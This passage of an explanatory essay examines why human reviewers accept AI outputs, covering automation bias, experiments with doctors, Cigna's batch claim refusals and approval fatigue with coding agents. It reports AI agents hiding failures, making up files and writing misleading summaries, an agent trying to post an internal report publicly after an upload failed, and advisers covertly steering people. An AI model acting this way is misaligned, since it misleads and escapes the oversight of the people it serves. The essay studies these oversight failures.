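Germenis gives a conceptual argument and does not measure how often doctors go wrong in this way. Germenis accepts that medicine has always revised its categories, but maintains that the revisions are now so frequent, and so closely tied to treatment decisions, that doctors must do more than add new facts to the old categories. "Deskilling" still seems a slightly misleading word for a skill that has not diminished. An insurer that tests its reviewers by having them decide old cases without the software could find their skills intact and miss that the cases now arriving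 require different skills.

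## Why reviewers tend to agree with the machine

A worker may be free to change the machine's answers and still accept almost all of them. How much this matters depends on what the changes would achieve, which we can estimate roughly with simple arithmetic.

### What a review step can add

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer puts every caught error right, then

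error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses and the second covers the errors the reviewer adds.

Suppose the insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors (40%) but wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct recommendations (2%). The 30 missed errors and 19 new ones make 49 wrong decisions, so the insurer has paid for 1,000 reviews to reduce the total by one.

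The same reviewer does much better with a worse machine, and does harm with a better one.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Missed | Added | Errors after review | Agreement rate | A perfect reviewer's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 | 90.4% | 80% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 96.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 | 97.6% | 99% |

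This reviewer breaks even when the machine is wrong about 4.8% of the time. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, a reviewer who still catches 40% of the errors has to spoil fewer than 0.4% of the correct outputs to be of any use. Becoming more suspicious won't achieve that, because a more suspicious reviewer changes more of the correct outputs as well as more of the wrong ones. The reviewer needs either more skill or information that the machine lacked.

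The formula gives all errors equal weight. As with overrides of a guideline, the reviewer can still be worth having if the corrections prevent wrongful refusals and the new errors only result in payment for unnecessary visits.

The agreement rate does not show whether the reviewer changed the right recommendations. A reviewer who approves every recommendation has an agreement rate of 100% and leaves 50 errors, about the same as the diligent reviewer in the example.

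Real agreement figures have the same weakness. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of research on remote consultations, covers a study of 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. But they had seen the list before choosing, so the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy. Estimating d and f requires knowing the right answers, for example by planting errors or having other experts judge the same cases without the machine.

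### Automation bias, anchoring and framing

Reviewers can agree with a wrong answer for several reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. This could happen with the kidney patients whom the English hospitals' alert missed.

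The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who studied automated aids like those used by pilots, argued that a cue from a machine makes people less likely to look for other information. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of AI in treating infectious diseases, quotes their explanation and gives a medical example. When a computer misread heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. The asthma reviewer who presses Approve without opening the file shows the same automation bias.

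Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on later estimates, and it occurs even when people don't trust the source of that value. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found that a house's list price influenced estate agents' valuations almost as much as students', although the agents largely denied it. An anchored reviewer does open the asthma patient's file, but has just read "Refuse" and takes the palpitations for a minor complaint.

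Reviewers may also agree because of how the machine frames the choice, through the options, facts and arguments it presents. If the only options are to approve or refuse a referral to a lung specialist, a reviewer can weigh the evidence carefully and still not consider that the patient's palpitations might call for a heart specialist.

We can tell these causes apart by changing the conditions. If the reviewer believes the recommendation came from a trainee, automation bias should weaken, but anchoring may not. If the reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the machine's, anchoring should weaken, but the screen still won't show a third option. Long queues and time pressure probably make all three worse.

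Most experiments don't separate the causes of agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The original paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller but still large drop among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The readers may have skipped their own checks, or they may have looked carefully and seen what the suggestion led them to expect, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

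### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

When an expert and a machine agree, both may simply have recognised the better answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, rules this out by using coin flips to decide which options an AI coding agent would favour. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates causes and effects, to analyse some data with the agent and recommend a policy.

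The participants knew the methods well but were new to farming. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026) that 65% of them had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and that all had passed a test on causal inference. A fictional farming cooperative was subsidising an advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

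The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could make a recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- They could measure productivity as the yield per hectare or as the yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare the change on farms that joined with the change on other farms over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare the farms' productivity levels and adjust for other differences between them.
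- They could estimate the effect on the enrolled farms only or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, had hidden instructions on which side to take for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. It had to make the best honest case for that side without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. Nobody told the participants about the instructions, and none suspected them.

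On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Someone who ignores the agent will still match a coin flip half the time, so the agent determined fewer than 86% of the choices. On the simplest reading, it determined 72%, and half of the remaining 28% matched by luck. The trial's main estimate is also 72: participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

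Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report on the trial. The agent's disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the sides the agent took on the four earlier choices were enough alone to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The result makes sense, though, because an analyst who has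 accepted the agent's measure, method, farms and weights gets an estimate clearly above or below the threshold, without the agent having to argue for a recommendation.

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were just as confident as the others.

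People who hear a good argument and accept it will naturally repeat it, so repetition alone is not a sign of thoughtlessness. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have seen an expert giving sensible reasons for each choice. The manager would have seen no sign that the same expert would probably have given sensible reasons for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

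KIberblick attributes the result to anchoring. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because participants who already had a position often gave it up. Framing probably contributed. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and on 39% of the decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The trial did not vary who spoke first or whether the agent presented both sides, so it cannot show how much each mattered.

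The hidden instruction is the main reason for caution about the 86% figure. An ordinary coding agent isn't instructed to argue for one side and might mention the alternatives more often. But when the researchers ran the agent without the instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In one respect this is more worrying than the trial, because coin flips spread the 50 analysts across both sides of every question, whereas an ordinary agent would push them all the same way. A board that consulted three analysts might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

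The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the stakes were low and the question fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about. That seems plausible. Few people have strong feelings about how to weight farms by output, but the same is true of many workplace decisions.

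The agent also helped the analysts. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Only 11 people worked without the agent, and they may have chosen to, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, an employer who read only these figures would want analysts to use the agent. According to the same report, experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

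A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to think that expertise helps. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud as they did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result.

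Because both options were defensible in Anthropic's trial, nobody who followed the agent made a mistake. A September 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues used decisions with better and worse answers. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called them helpful. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial, these advisers were trying to mislead, so the experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary error. But it does suggest that how helpful reviewers find a system is a poor test of whether it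 is right.

### Three experiments with doctors

Doctors have much more training in diagnosis than most people have in choosing fitness trackers, and they know that mistakes can kill. In three recent experiments, doctors received wrong advice from an AI.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see the model's genuine recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

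Physicians offered only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The share of cases with a correct leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, physicians in the second group still reached the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. So they rejected or never consulted much of the bad advice, but it still lowered their accuracy.

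The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show that the bad advice was worse than none. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), did include that comparison. It reported accuracy of 73% without AI and about 62% with a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the experiment's main finding was that biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

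Doctors eventually see whether their patients recover, which might teach them that a machine is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two experiments involving 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

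In the first experiment, which involved 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of those it had labelled hardly sensitive, and many patients therefore missed a treatment that would have helped them. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the right answer to be 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average rating was almost exactly right for the hardly sensitive group, at 51, but too high for the "highly sensitive" group, at 69.5.

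In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Part of this mistake has little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The labels account for the gap between the two ratings.

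Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that gradually stopped working. They call all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. All the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was wrong on all of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen as an extra sign that something was broken.

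The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone was 90% accurate in the first block, so they would have done better by accepting everything. By the formula, they must have changed at least a tenth of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the last block they caught 58% of its errors, a higher rate than the reviewer in the example, but still accepted the other 42%.

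Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their classification, which should have protected them from anchoring. In the last block, however, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it clearly doesn't support the expectation that deciding first helps.

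The group that decided first also shows how well people could do alone. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards were better than their final ones. After listening to the recording and reaching a view, these participants often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

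### Whether agreement is reasonable

One objection is that people should agree with an adviser who is usually right. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, an AI classifies 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, they will disagree on 224. The AI will be right in 192 of those cases and the doctor in 32. A doctor who always defers to the AI will make 40 errors instead of 200, and so should defer unless there is a specific reason to think a case is unusual.

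Trials offer some support for relying on the machine. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish screening programme with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. In another trial, doctors agreed with GPT-4 too little. Those with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

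The objection defends the individual doctor well but the confirmation workflow poorly. If the doctor always defers to the software, d and f are both zero and the review changes nothing. An employer who relies on the doctor as a check needs someone who can pick out the 32 cases without losing many of the 192. To do that, the doctor needs a reason to treat those cases differently, such as a symptom the software left out, and reviewers find such reasons only if they look for them.

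Planted errors are not enough to refute the objection either. Anyone who sensibly follows a reliable adviser will go wrong when the adviser does. In the Pakistani trial, half of the advice given to one group was wrong, and the physicians had no reason to expect this.

A better design compares people who see the machine's wrong answers with people who do not. Suppose that 60% of doctors who see a wrong suggestion give the same wrong diagnosis, and that 40% of doctors who never see it do so too. The suggestion accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 40 come from doctors and software making the same mistakes on misleading cases. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, a drop that shared mistakes cannot explain.

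In Anthropic's study, a coin flip decided which option the agent favored, so shared insight or shared mistakes can't explain why participants tended to agree with it. Following the agent may still have been reasonable, since the participants didn't know about the coin flips and had good grounds to think Claude Code competent. But deference to a good adviser doesn't explain how they described their choices. People who knowingly defer to an expert usually mention the expert when asked for their reasons, and 85% of these participants never mentioned the agent.

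The experiments by Vinas and colleagues address the objection more directly, since each physician could watch the labels fail. But each physician had little evidence to go on. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. With numbers that small, the recovery rates in the two groups would differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time by chance alone. A physician who began with some faith in the labels could reasonably have kept some of it. Vinas and colleagues concede that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference to an outside system when the disease is unfamiliar. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for a useless drug being rated at 67.6.

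Schlicker and colleagues' experiment is the hardest to explain as reasonable agreement, because participants' final answers were worse than their first ones. Deferring made sense at the start. But a doctor who is right 80% of the time, and has read that the AI is right 96% of the time, should expect to disagree with it on about two recordings in ten. By the last block, such a doctor would have disagreed on about eight in ten, a clear sign that something had gone wrong.

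The experiment gave no feedback on which answers were correct, so a run of disagreements might have meant that the AI was failing or that the doctor was bad at interpreting heart sounds. The fall in confidence suggests that many participants drew the second conclusion. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which trust in a machine fell rapidly after people saw it make an error and was slow to return, and in which physicians and patients forgave software less readily than they forgave doctors. In this experiment, participants could see that the AI disagreed with them but not whether it was wrong. The insurance reviewer is in much the same position because they may never hear about a refused patient again.

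## Approving many outputs under time pressure

In the Pakistani trial of wrong diagnostic advice, doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Reviewers at work often have far less time, because software can produce recommendations much faster than anyone can read the files they are based on.

### Reading time and queue length

Suppose the asthma reviewer spends seven hours a day on reviews. The software's summary of each case is 60 words long and the full file is 3,000. At 240 words a minute, the summary takes 15 seconds to read and the file takes 12.5 minutes. The reviewer reads every summary and spends the remaining time reading full files chosen at random. As in the earlier example, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, but this time the mistakes can be found only by reading the full file. The reviewer catches every mistake in the cases whose files they read.

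| Cases a day | Average time per case | Files opened | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 minutes | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | about 4 minutes | 31 | 5 | about 1.6 | about 3.4 |
| 420 | 1 minute | 25 | 21 | about 1.3 | about 19.7 |
| 1,680 | 15 seconds | 0 | 84 | 0 | 84 |

The reviewer catches between one and two errors a day whether the queue holds 30 cases or 420, because the length of the day limits how many files they can open. Almost all the additional errors in the longer queue get through. The cost of reviewing each case falls by 93%, so an insurer that tracks only this cost will think the longer queue is a success.

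A reviewer who can pick out doubtful-looking cases from the summaries will do better than one who opens files at random, but not when the summary leaves out the decisive fact, such as the asthma patient's palpitations.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, because they gave up searching sooner. Reading a medical file is a different task, so the numbers may not apply to it. If the pattern does, making the software more accurate will also make its remaining errors harder to catch.

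Reviewers working to a quota fall behind when they stop to check. With a target of 420 cases a day, opening one file puts an insurance reviewer about 12 cases behind. At NUMMI, the car factory where workers wrote their own procedures, anyone who saw a defect could pull a cord to get help and, if necessary, stop the line. The whole factory shared that delay, whereas the insurance reviewer's delay lowers only their own daily count, and the benefit of checking goes to a patient they will never meet.

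### Cigna's claim reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had a list of tests and procedures it considered acceptable for particular diagnoses. It called the list PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

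When a doctor billed Cigna for a listed test, software compared the test's code with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the codes did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors the company employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these refusals electronically in batches, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took "all of 10 seconds".

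According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

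The system also made small claims worth refusing. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor checking the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Refusing those claims by ordinary review would probably have cost more than it saved, so many of them would never have faced refusal without quick sign-off.

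Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so the medical directors would seldom learn that they had signed a wrong one.

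Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that the system speeds up payment and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the system, and that refusals through the system make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already had the treatment when a claim is refused, and their doctors can appeal or resubmit the bill with another diagnosis code. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to refuse them.

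The 94% and 1.2-second figures are compatible because medical directors never saw the claims that Cigna paid automatically. Neither figure shows how many of the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it was meant to stop payment for care that was unnecessary or even harmful. A fixed list may do that well. But the doctor's signature added nothing if the codes were enough to settle a claim, and 1.2 seconds was too short to read the patient's record if the claim required it, as van Terheyden's apparently did.

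A congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the PXDX system later in 2023. ProPublica reported that the letter cited a different group of Cigna refusals, those for prior authorization, where about 80% of appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower. But if 5% of patients appealed their PXDX refusals and 80% of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would still reverse only 4% of the refusals.

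### Lawsuits and state laws since 2023

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide whether care was medically necessary, because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

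At that stage a court must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PXDX, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission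 to represent other patients, and the court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

State legislatures have required insurers to involve a person when they refuse coverage. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026 and six that had done so earlier. From January 2027, Georgia will prohibit decisions based solely on AI or other software and require a licensed health care provider to review and approve each refusal. Utah will require refusals to rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgement. A weaker bill in Oklahoma would require qualified professionals to review each decision, but Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* notes that it would not require independent judgement or stop them from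 relying on the AI's output.

None of the provisions that RISE Health describes sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds might therefore satisfy a law that requires only review and approval, but it would be much harder to argue that the doctor had used independent judgement on each one. Some of the laws would also not cover a system like PXDX. Iowa's, for example, covers prior authorization, whereas PXDX deals with bills for care that patients have already received. Cigna also maintains that PXDX involves no algorithms or AI.

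### Approval fatigue

Reviewing was the job of Cigna's medical directors, but people who use coding and office agents have to review outputs while trying to get something else done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this double role leads to approval fatigue, a decline in attention from having to approve repeatedly.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a payment page. The agent asks permission to read a file, run some tests and install a package, and the developer agrees each time. The twentieth request is to delete a folder. To judge it, the developer has to know what the folder contains, whether other programs use it, and how deleting it fits into the agent's plan. This information may be in the agent's reasoning, commands or other output, but the agent produces these faster than the developer can read them. Pressing Approve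 takes a second and lets the developer continue working. Mitchell and colleagues point out that guidelines call for people to check such requests but don't address whether anyone could realistically do so every time.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond. If a company counts every approval as a success, a tired user who approves a fluent but poor plan rewards the agent for producing more like it. Over time, agents could produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, without anybody intending this. They present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened to any particular agent.

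Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The researchers' position paper draws mostly on other people's research and users' own reports, so experiments are needed to test whether people improve.

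### Reasons for checking less

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Many had good reasons. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them, or when the AI had done well before. One said that once the system was clearly doing a good job, "I can offload this." Another knew they were checking too little and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realized only afterwards that they had checked too little, such as when an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

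The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it made a silent error, which the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could test the code, read it or question the agent until they were satisfied.

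Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of this gap must be the time it took to make the correction, so it doesn't prove that giving people five more minutes would have helped.

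In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but often what they did could not reveal the error. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

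After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were better aimed, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the finding somewhat supports the view that people can adapt when they learn what they missed. Cigna's medical directors and most users of coding agents rarely get such feedback.

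A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent errors before and after a visible failure.

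A third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent error. This high rate probably made people do better than they would at work, because people search less persistently when errors are rare. But low stakes may have made them do worse. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been important.

Checking less can be sensible. If one permission request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for about 56 hours, on average, to find one dangerous request. That is worth the time if the request could delete a customer database, but not if the worst it could do is delete a scratch file. As with the insurance quota, though, the person reading the requests may not be the one who would suffer the loss.

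### What Anthropic's figures show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure covers only the prompts they saw. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything.

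These figures show that many people do not think the prompts are worth the interruption, but not how often those people are wrong. Letting an agent run its tests without asking is reasonable, and someone who turns off all the prompts may be using a computer with nothing valuable on it.

Anthropic's test, in which paid testers reviewed commands that included planted dangerous ones, provides better evidence of approval fatigue. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue would produce this decline, but so would learning, because each harmless prompt gives a tester a little more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The users in the interviews similarly relaxed after the AI had done well. Giving testers a break might help distinguish the two explanations, since rest should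 restore a tired person's attention but not change what they had learned to expect. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw few, unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. Fatigue can therefore explain only a small part of the misses, and shorter sessions alone would not have made these testers reliable. Some may not have recognised the commands as dangerous, or may have stopped reading prompts long before they joined the study.

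Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people may use manual approval for work where a mistake does serious damage. The company was also arguing for auto mode when it published these figures.

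### Approving from the agent's own summary

An agent that works for an hour without interruption usually ends with a short report, which the user relies on to decide whether to accept the work. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but the user now depends on the agent to describe its own mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or making up files. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This shortcut saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan without reporting it.

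A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose an office agent has to total last quarter's refusals from three regional files, but one file is missing. It adds up the other two and reports, "I have calculated the total from the regional files and updated the report." The manager has no reason to doubt the number, however slowly they read the summary. To find the omission, they have to open the source files, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

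An omission like this is more serious when the agent has tried to get around the obstacle. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Without the block, a summary that said only "I have shared the report" would have been true, but it would have left out the failed upload, the one detail likely to make the user ask where the report had gone.

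## What approving does to skill and to the sense of agency

A manager checking an agent's total against the regional files will notice a missing file only if they know which files should be there. People usually learn such things by doing the work, and in a confirmation workflow the machine does most of that work.

### Bainbridge's argument

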